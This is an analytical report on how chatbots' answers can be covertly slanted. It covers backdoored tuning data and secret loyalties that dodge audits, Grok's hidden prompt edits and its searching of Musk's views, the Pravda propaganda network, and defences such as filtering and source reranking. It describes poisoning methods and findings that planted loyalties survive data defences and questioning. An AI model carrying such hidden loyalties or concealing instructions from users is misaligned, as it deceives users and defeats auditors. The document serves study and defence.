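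They called this virtual prompt injection. Rossi and colleagues classify it as a kind of indirect prompt injection, but that label could mislead an investigator into searching web pages for an instruction. The model's input contains no such instruction, because the attack happened during tuning.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, a small chatbot tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of these (1%) with poisoned ones, running separate attacks to make the answers more negative and more positive. They then had ChatGPT judge the answers to 200 new questions on each topic.

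| Topic | Negative answers, before and after a negative attack | Positive answers, before and after a positive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | 82% → 97% |
| Abortion | 10% → 32% | 35.5% → 73% |

Fifty-two poisoned examples made 40% of the answers about Biden negative, and 26 examples made 26% negative. Openly giving the clean model the same instruction made only 11% of its answers negative.

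Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the attack. The average mark GPT-4 gave answers on general subjects barely changed (from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10), but its mark for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources.

Removing low-quality examples before tuning largely stopped the attacks that slanted answers against Biden and OpenAI, but worked less well for abortion. Telling the tuned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on Alpaca. It worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

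### Hidden loyalties in newer models

Alpaca and the BBC summariser are now outdated. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) revisits the problem with the model's builder as the attacker. Builders can poison as much of the tuning data as they want and then upload the model for others to use.

One study tested several attacks on Llama 2, an old model, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for negativity. The virtual prompt method raised the average from 0.13 to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how the data was prepared. Attempts to make the model more positive never brought the score below 0.10.

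Das and colleagues conclude that positive bias is harder to plant, but their scale measures only negativity, so it may miss a change from neutral to favourable. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found that the share doubled on abortion. The newer result from Das and colleagues therefore gives companies little reassurance about covert promotion. Das and colleagues also tested two methods of removing the backdoors. Both reduced the bias, but they made the model less capable or required a lot of extra computing.

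The poisoned examples needn't mention the subject. For *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer that referred to the subject or showed detectable affection for it. The remaining answers looked like training in brevity. One, for instance, explained an API as "A software intermediary". Models tuned on these answers, including GPT-4.1, still became much more likely to name the subject when asked for their favourite leader or country, for example.

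This attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model rewrote every answer and one in which the filtering model was told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. The attack's effect varied widely between models. After tuning on the Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Gemma 4 12B in 6%, while models tuned on clean data never named him.

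In the main tests, the attacker wrote the whole tuning set, which fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who slips in a few examples. Naming a favourite politician is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show that the model would give slanted answers about that politician's record.

Researchers now call the broader problem a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises how Kwon and colleagues classify such models. The loyalty may appear only at a fixed trigger or whenever the model judges the context suitable. The model may have one set response or choose its own way to help the principal.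 Spinning uses a fixed trigger, so testing a list of names can expose it. A model that judges for itself when to help would be much harder to expose this way.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors could find a secret loyalty by questioning a model. They tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views. Such answers break content rules, so this isn't a content manipulation attack, but the auditing problem is similar.

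The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. When auditors didn't know which politician benefited, their prepared questions never revealed it, even if they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they did know the politician, the best technique still succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

Checking the tuning data worked better. A monitoring model could pick out poisoned conversations, though less precisely as their share of the data fell. These conversations openly encouraged violence, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with that of Draganov and colleagues. Examples that only praise a politician would probably be harder to pick out.

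### Grok in 2025

The best-known cases in a real product involve Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users complained.

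On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

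Users noticed the May change because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. An edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

Over a weekend in early July, xAI changed the prompt again. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes The Verge's report that the prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, followed by "No need to repeat this to the user". That weekend, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominated the leadership of major Hollywood studios and influenced their content. NBC News found that before the update, Grok had criticised such claims as antisemitic myths. The earlier answer is a rough baseline, but one answer from each period isn't enough to rule out chance.

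On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later apologised in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Its engineers found the responsible lines by testing different versions of the instructions. xAI said it had removed the old code and would publish the new prompt.

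xAI blamed instructions that told Grok to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer looking for slanted instructions might have approved them. xAI's account also doesn't explain the Hollywood answer, which Grok gave the weekend before the faulty update went live on a Monday night.

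If the explanation for 8 July is right, that episode was an accident, not an attack. The changes of February and May fit the definition much better, because somebody deliberately and covertly changed Grok's answers about a political subject. The July instruction about the media is harder to classify. xAI had published it on GitHub, but few users would look there, and the instruction itself barred Grok from mentioning it to them.

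A model can also come to favor its owner without being instructed to. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This description fits Grok 4, which users saw searching for Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said the model had reasoned that, because it had no opinions of its own, it should look up those of its company or Musk. xAI then changed the prompt. If that account is right, nobody planted the loyalty, though knowingly leaving it in place would have been deliberate.

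### When steering by the owner becomes an attack

The simplest case is an employee who secretly changes the prompt against company policy. Outsiders usually have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. An edit history would settle the question, but xAI didn't publish one for the May incident.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, conclude that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators, and compare this with what the companies say about their products. OpenAI's rules forbid its assistant to steer users through selective emphasis or omission, and Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests. A company that makes such a promise and secretly trains its model to protect the company's reputation is deceiving its users. But finding that a model downplays its creator's controversies doesn't prove that the company deliberately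 trained it to, since the model could also learn this from tuning examples written by the company's staff.

When the law requires a provider to slant its model's answers, this changes who is responsible for the slant, but users may still not know about it. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. DeepSeek therefore can't freely choose how its Chinese service discusses Taiwan or the Communist Party. Because the law is public, users in China may know roughly what to expect.

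The measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, but a slant trained into DeepSeek's open-weight model also reaches users elsewhere, who may not know that their assistant runs on it. DeepSeek could tell users which subjects the law restricts, and operators abroad could say whose model they use. Unlike a refusal, a fluent answer that leaves out a massacre doesn't show the user that something is missing, and it is still an attack if the provider presents it as impartial.

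Payment raises a similar problem. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required search services to disclose advertisements and payments for higher rankings. It is unclear how this rule, written for lists of search results, applies to a chatbot that recommends one product in a sentence. OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says they don't influence the answers. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the company decides who sees the advertisements.

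### Editorial freedom and disclosure

Owners have a good argument for being allowed to slant their products. No way of tuning a model is neutral. Newspapers also have political leanings, and readers who dislike one can buy another. A regulator that could require chatbots to be neutral would also decide what neutral means, and a government could use that power to impose its own views.

xAI makes open use of this freedom. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that Musk promoted Grok 4.20, released in early 2026, as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered no, while ChatGPT and Claude said yes and Gemini called the question complex. Nobody who follows Musk would be surprised by the direction of Grok's answers, so this is hardly covert. But an xAI spokesperson also described them as "unfiltered,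 evidence-based". A user who believes that has learned that the other chatbots are biased, not that this one has a point of view.

The case for disclosure starts with how chatbots differ from newspapers. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same article, so a rival can quote it and point out what it omits. Chatbot answers are private and vary between users. Phan and colleagues add that people often see language models, unlike editorial voices, as neutral authorities.

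Disclosure would also let a provider keep any political line it liked, as long as it told users about that line, any payments that affect answers, and any subjects restricted by law. This seems a fair condition for editorial freedom, though it has a commercial disadvantage, since people are harder to persuade when they think a model is biased.

Checking what the owner discloses is harder. Published system prompts helped journalists find Grok's instruction about the media, but they don't show how a model was tuned. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to influence the public would prefer to train the slant into the model, because a prompt can leak. A rule that covered only prompts would give such a developer another reason to use training instead. Providers could also publish their guidelines for raters and the sources of their tuning data, but outsiders would still have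 to trust that nothing was left out.

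## Judging a real campaign: Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

As far as anyone knows, the people who run the Pravda network can only publish pages that search tools or training datasets may pick up, and cannot edit a chatbot's system prompt or choose its tuning examples. Journalists and officials often cite the network as proof that Russia has manipulated Western chatbots. To judge that claim, an investigator has to ask whether somebody covertly runs the network, whether they meant it to influence models, whether its pages reach chatbots' answers, and whether those answers would be different without it.

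### What the network publishes

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The sites appear to be independent of one another, so their shared link to TigerWeb is good evidence that somebody runs the network covertly.

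The network uses software to copy items from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translate them, and post them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages, organisations and individual leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. It does no reporting of its own. The translation is often careless. On the Taiwanese site, for example, BRICS became "BRIKS", the Russian spelling in Latin letters. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) lists 182 web addresses but 97 distinct sites, because many of the addresses lead to the same sites.

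The best-known estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted the articles that ten of the sites published in 48 hours and scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles counted, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The researchers think it is too low because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard then gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, although the sample dates from early 2025. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million a year. All these figures include many duplicates.

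### Was it built for models?

The American Sunlight Project named the tactic LLM grooming and argued that the network's main audience was probably software. Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. Russia's propagandists can build attractive sites when they want readers, as RT's site shows, so the researchers inferred that the network had another purpose.

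They also offered two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The network may aim to saturate the internet so that other people quote it, or to make a claim more believable by having it appear in many places. Some evidence supports the first. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. Through such links, even a site that nobody visits can reach human readers. But developers train models on Wikipedia, so the same links would also help someone trying to groom models.

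A more mundane explanation is that the operators are paid for volume, or that the software is cheap to keep running. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Low readership is therefore only modest evidence of grooming. Suppose an investigator initially considers grooming 50% likely. If 90% of grooming operations and 60% of operations with other motives would produce neglected sites with few readers, finding such sites raises the probability of grooming only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

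Some of the supporting evidence is even weaker. The American Sunlight Project notes that the network's operators optimised its pages for search engines, but people were doing that long before chatbots existed. It also dates the network to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, but a footnote in the same document gives early 2022, and NewsGuard gives April 2022. If those earlier dates are right, the operators didn't build the network for chatbots, though they may have adapted it later. The mass copying is also an odd way to influence training, since developers try to remove duplicates from their training data.

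John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has made the most direct statement of intent. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". So at least one pro-Russian propagandist wanted to influence AI. But Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, and NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs the Pravda network.

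Other organisations soon dropped the American Sunlight Project's doubts about intent. The project had written that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood models, and *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers' article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, referred to a "potential intent". Eight days after the original report, NewsGuard said it had "confirmed" that the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, states as fact that the Kremlin is grooming models. In April 2026 DFRLab called the intent almost certain. These organisations had learned more about where the network's pages end up, but had published little new evidence about their purpose.

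### What the audits counted

Researchers can check whether the network's claims and pages appear in chatbots' answers, whatever its operators want. NewsGuard did so in March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues tried some of the same questions the following month. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for ISD, covers citations in five languages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test it ran with NewsGuard, using false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The largest study is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga.

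| Audit | Questions | Languages | Systems | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each worded three ways; 450 answers | English | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13, based on false claims; 416 answers | English | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | Confirming the claim; linking to the Pravda network | 5%; 8% |
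| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15, about the war in Ukraine; 300 answers | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 15 false claims, each worded two ways; 180 answers | English | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
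| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | About the Latvian election; 18,263 answers | Latvian, Russian, English | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 4.0% in Latvian, 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English |

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported another investigation of citations, in which researchers found chatbots drawing on an outlet under EU sanctions.

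None of these researchers removed the network's pages and asked the questions again, so their results measure how often certain claims or sources appear, not how many answers the network changed. NewsGuard's 33.6% is especially easy to misread as a measure of the network's effect. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had spread, but the network copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from RT or social media. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim and 56 linked to the network, including some that debunked the claim. At least 95 of the 151 therefore had no link to the network, though two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

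For a rough comparison, NewsGuard had tested the leading chatbots in mid-2024 on false stories from Dougan's fake news sites, and the chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time. That is almost the same as the 33.6% for the Pravda network's claims, even though Dougan's sites were a different operation. The 33.6% may therefore reflect how chatbots of that period handled this type of question more than anything specific to the Pravda network.

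NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. Alongside the March audit, it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations. The count may still be correct, but readers have good reason to want the full set of questions and answers, which Alyukov and colleagues complain NewsGuard did not publish.

### Why the figures differ

The wording of the questions makes a large difference. Maristany de las Casas asked about each topic in three ways. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting one. One of these requests came from a supposed journalist who wanted sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The headline figure of 18% gives the three types equal weight, but nobody knows how often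 real users ask each type. In NewsGuard's March audit, a third of the questions came from a "malign actor", a type that NPR left out. Some of these questions included attempts to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as repeating a claim. In the NPR test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful debunk, and under NewsGuard's 2025 rules, a claim repeated "only with a caveat urging caution" counted as misinformation. Researchers who checked only for a warning would have passed the answer.

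Refusals can also make failure rates hard to compare. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24% failure rate on the Pravda network's claims, which includes answers in which the chatbot failed to respond. The March rate of 33.6% excludes non-responses, and adding them raises it to 51.8%. The failure rate therefore apparently fell by more than half from March to May, if the questions were similarly difficult.

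Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others cautioned the reader, though about a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly called it a source of disinformation. Two-thirds of the answers that confirmed a false claim came from Gemini, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. If planted pages had caused the false answers, Copilot should have given more of them than Gemini did.

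Audits that count citations often produce more alarming headlines. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts. The researchers counted citations of state-aligned media, but a chatbot may cite such media to support an accurate sentence about what a government said.

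Some results count chatbots instead of answers. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to each of five chatbots, and four of the five cited Russian-funded outlets or sites that spread Kremlin narratives. That share is much higher than ISD's 18%, but each chatbot had four chances to cite such a source. If 18% of answers contain such a citation and the answers are independent, a chatbot that answers four questions has a 55% chance of producing at least one.

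The results also depend on whether researchers count open state media or only covert sites. In ISD's 300 answers, just two links led to the Pravda network. The rest of the 18% came from outlets such as RT and Sputnik, sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies, and other known influence operations. A figure for "Russian propaganda" can therefore be high even when the Pravda network contributes almost nothing.

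Language appears to matter little in ISD's results, but Maristany de las Casas did not test Russian. NewsGuard included Russian in its audit of seven languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that failure rates were above 50% in both Russian and Chinese, again counting non-responses as failures. This fits the evidence that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with a controlled press.

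Finally, the systems change, sometimes because of the audit. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's report and asked them almost seven weeks after it came out, which gave the companies time to correct the answers. After NPR shared some failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Repeating published questions may therefore show only that a company has fixed those particular answers.

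Chatbots debunked false claims in 48% of answers in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit and in about three-quarters of answers in the 2026 test. They may well have improved, but the later test covered six chatbots instead of ten and had no malign questions, so it's unclear how much of the increase is due to better chatbots.

### The Latvian election study

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues studied which sources AI assistants give voters before an election. They analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rates also varied substantially between assistants.

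Overt Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the hostile citations, while the Pravda network supplied only 1%. If every affected answer contained just one hostile citation and the 1% applied equally to each language, about three or four in every thousand Russian-language answers would link to the network. The figure would be higher if some answers contained several hostile citations, but it would probably still be small.

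The rate of hostile citations did not rise before the election. The researchers conclude that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages, not from coordinated interference. They made the same comparison for the 2026 Swedish election and found hostile sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers, a high rate that a campaign aimed at Latvian voters would not explain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute part of Latvia's higher figure to its Russian-language media, which Russia has long tried to influence.

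The answers were generally factual, so the 34.6% figure measures exposure to certain sources and doesn't mean that a third of the answers misled anyone. But the assistants rarely labeled sources as state-affiliated. A voter who sees a Russian ministry listed beside an independent newspaper, with no label on either, may trust both equally.

Most of these citations are to outlets like RT that publish openly under their own names, so they are not evidence of a content manipulation attack. The Pravda network's sites hide who runs them and pass off copied material as local news, so they would meet the definition if their operators intend to influence chatbots.

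### How many people see such answers

The American Sunlight Project has also tried to estimate how often people encounter this material. In the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, it arrives at a minimum of 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month in the EU. The calculation for each country is:

exposed answers = population × share using chatbots for news × share of interest in Ukraine × prompts per visit × 18%

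The second term comes from a Reuters survey, the third from Google Trends, the fourth from a study of how people use chatbots, and the 18% from ISD. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month, whether or not they show Russian influence.

The estimate for Germany is 126,710 exposed answers a month, which implies about 704,000 answers about Ukraine in total. The researchers estimate that about 4% of Germans, or 3.4 million people, use chatbots for news, and they count one visit per person each month. They are therefore assuming roughly one answer about Ukraine for every five visits.

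One visit a month is almost certainly too low an estimate, as the American Sunlight Project acknowledges. If people visited once a week, the total would rise to about 2.2 million.

The estimate of interest in Ukraine could be too high or too low. Google Trends scores topics relative to one another, so the result depends on which topics the researchers compare. In their example, two search terms score 100 and 50, which gives the second a 33% share. Adding a third term that also scored 50 would cut that share to 25%, even if nobody's interest had changed. People may also ask chatbots about different subjects than they search for on Google.

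The 18% is the most questionable figure, because two-thirds of ISD's questions were loaded. Using the 11% rate for neutral questions instead lowers the total to about 308,000. The 18% also covers answers that cited any Russian state-attributed source, whereas the American Sunlight Project set out to count "groomed outputs". Only two of ISD's links led to the Pravda network, so at most two answers in 300 contained a link to it.

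| What counts as exposure | Share of answers | Monthly total at one visit a month | Monthly total at one visit a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Russian state-attributed source | 18% | 504,000 | 2.2 million |
| The same, neutral questions only | 11% | 308,000 | 1.3 million |
| A link to the Pravda network | 0.7% | 19,000 | 81,000 |

The last row is very uncertain because it is based on only two links. At one visit a month, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 67,000 due to chance alone.

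Web traffic offers a rough check. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025, or about 100,000 a month. If all of these visits came from the 504,060 answers, one exposed reader in five would have opened a Russian link, which seems high. The visits could have come from any country and any subject, but they suggest that half a million is not too high an estimate of citations of Russian sources in general.

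These citations are still a small part of what people read. ChatGPT had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in September 2025, according to OpenAI figures cited by Odessa Journal. If each of the 504,060 answers went to a different user, 0.4% of users would see one in a given month. Seeing a citation, perhaps under an accurate answer, is also far from being persuaded.

### Grooming, missing sources or search habits

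The audits suggest three explanations for why Russian material appears in chatbots' answers. One of them, grooming, concerns why somebody published the pages, and the other two concern why a chatbot used them, so all three could be true of the same answer. But they lead to different predictions about what should be most common.

| Main cause | What it predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
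| Deliberate grooming by the Pravda network | Frequent links to the network, and more of them as it grows or an election approaches | Few links in most audits; no rise in hostile citations before the Latvian election |
| Lack of better sources | Problems mainly on obscure questions | True of links to the Pravda network in 2025; not true of hostile citations in Latvia |
| Retrieval habits | Mostly open state media; the same kinds of source in ordinary search results; large differences between languages and products | All three, though ISD found little difference between western European languages |

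Alyukov and colleagues favour the second explanation. None of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network came from their three broad questions about claims the press had widely debunked. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from other questions that closely matched stories found only on the network, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of question.

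That argument is sound if grooming works through training, which could affect a model's answers on many subjects, but it is much weaker if grooming works through retrieval. A propagandist who understood search would target the narrow questions that other sites ignore, so a page cited because of a data void may have been written to exploit it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such gaps artificially. Their 416 answers also come from only 13 questions, too few to say much about other subjects. The evidence supports their conclusion that ordinary users rarely see the network's pages, but not the stronger claim in their subtitle that these references reflect "information gaps, not manipulation".

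In the Latvian results, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is hard to explain by a lack of sources. But a shortage in one language may still play a part, because a topic can be well documented in Latvian and English while having little independent coverage in Russian.

How chatbots retrieve pages best explains the citations. A search in Russian returns many pages in Russian, and Russian state media publish a lot in that language. NPR found that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, which suggests that the problem comes from search. It also found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search results did, though the AI summaries above those results did so more often. The comparison is imperfect, because NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if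 every relevant link repeated the falsehood. But showing whether chatbots have made matters worse requires a comparison with ordinary search, and most of the other audits lack one.

Search habits don't easily explain why Gemini confirmed false claims without linking to the Pravda network. Those answers could come from its training, from sources it didn't show, or from a tendency to accept whatever the question assumes. Search habits also don't rule out grooming. The network's operators may be trying to influence chatbots and mostly failing, and an attempt is enough to meet the definition of an attack.

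A provider could measure the network's effect directly by running real questions from its logs through its search tool with and without the network's sites. Because the network copies its articles from other outlets, the provider should also run a third version that removes every copy of those articles, including the originals. If the answers change only in the third version, the original outlets were enough to produce the earlier answers and the network added nothing. Proving intent requires evidence from the operators, such as a contract that pays for appearances in chatbot answers, instructions to TigerWeb's staff, or pages that the sites show only to AI companies' crawlers.

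## Choosing defences for each route

A company can protect its chatbot from planted pages without proving who published them or why. It probably already has a model trained to refuse certain requests and a filter that checks finished answers. Both safeguards react to forbidden content, but a friendly recommendation of the wrong product, such as a wristband, contains none. A stricter filter would only block harmless answers more often, and it couldn't restore a fact that the model left out.

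Wu and Saxena found that telling the model to think critically about its sources doesn't help much either. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) suggests a reason: the more faithfully a model follows the material it fetches, the more likely its answer is to take on the material's stance. Developers can't simply train models to follow their sources less closely, because following sources reduces invented facts.

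Users are also unreliable at detecting manipulation. *DiscourseFlip* (2026) studied one group who used a manipulated system and reported their opinions, and another who looked for signs of manipulation in the same system. The first group's opinions shifted substantially, but the second group mostly failed to connect the manipulation with the subject the attack targeted.

### Filtering the training data

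Developers can remove propaganda before training if they can find it. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open-weight model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded websites on blacklists of propaganda domains, such as those that Latvia's media regulator restricts. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde used a program to sort the documents into 200 groups based on which words tend to occur together. It then deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

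Filtering by topic doesn't require anyone to read the documents one by one. It also catches copies on websites that aren't on any blacklist, which matters because copies of Chinese state media had spread far beyond known government and news sites.

But the filter removes text by subject, whatever its slant, so it would also delete an exiled newspaper's reports on the war, a historian's account of Stalin's terror and a gay Russian's blog. Bergmanis and colleagues ran benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge on the finished model, which don't show whether the filter reduced slant.

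Such a filter can also create a data void. Suppose it leaves 100 of 10,000 Russian documents about a war, and a propagandist later gets 100 new pages past it. Those pages now make up half of the model's Russian text on the war. Without the filter, they would have made up about 1%. The model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian or English text, but what it learns in one language carries over only partly to another.

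Removing duplicates is less contentious. Tilde counted a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs were. A rule like this limits the effect of mass copying regardless of the text's politics, though a campaign can get around it by rewriting each copy. Tilde didn't run this step on its English data because there was too much of it, and relied on the original curators' work instead.

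A developer's ordinary tuning on clean conversations may also remove a planted preference. It mostly did in the experiment with brands such as Citroën and Renault, but in another experiment planted beliefs survived tuning. An operator that licenses a finished model can do none of this and has to ask which filters its supplier used.

### Rating and varying the sources

An operator has much more control over retrieval. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one of the simplest defences:

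score = similarity × λ

Here λ is a rating that the operator assigns to each type of source. On a collection of 120 health documents, the share of the top five results counted as correct rose from 48% to 72%. The calculation takes almost no time, but the operator has to choose the ratings. The unreliable sources in this test could also be identified from their labels, which a real attacker would try to prevent.

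The earlier wristband example shows what happens when the label is wrong. The maker had reworded a sponsored article so that its score rose to 0.77 and it pushed a consumer group's report out of the five passages the model reads. Suppose the operator sets λ at 0.7 for anything a manufacturer wrote or paid for, and at 1 for everything else. The sponsored article falls to 0.54 and the consumer group's report returns. But if the maker pays a newspaper to host the article without a label, the article keeps its 0.77. The maker's own product page, which falls from 0.81 to 0.57, drops out instead, so the model reads the disguised advertisement rather than the open one.

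*ReliableRAG* (2026) tests a related defence under two conditions. The ideal condition gives every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every planted document a score of 1. In the other, a model assigns scores from 0 to 10. Results from the ideal condition show how well the method could work if the false documents were already known, so a buyer should ask which condition a vendor's figures come from.

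Another approach is to vary the passages, so that a model doesn't read five versions of the same argument. Wu and Saxena tested three methods that do this. With five or ten planted passages, all three still let a substantial number through and lost much of the relevant genuine material. Two of them lost between 42% and 65% of it, depending on the number planted. Those two methods penalise passages that resemble each other, but an attacker can have a language model write ten passages that take the same side in different words. On settled questions, forcing variety can also bring in a fringe view that the evidence doesn't justify including.

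### Putting five passages to a vote

A model normally reads all its passages together, so one of them can affect how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the model answer from each passage separately and combining the answers. For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote. For free text, one version extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone.

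Suppose a chatbot fetches five passages for a factual yes-or-no question and returns the majority answer. Any planted passages give the wrong answer. The correct answer wins only if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones. The last column of the table assumes that each honest passage is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Planted passages | Honest passages | Honest votes needed | Chance of a correct result |
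|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 94% |
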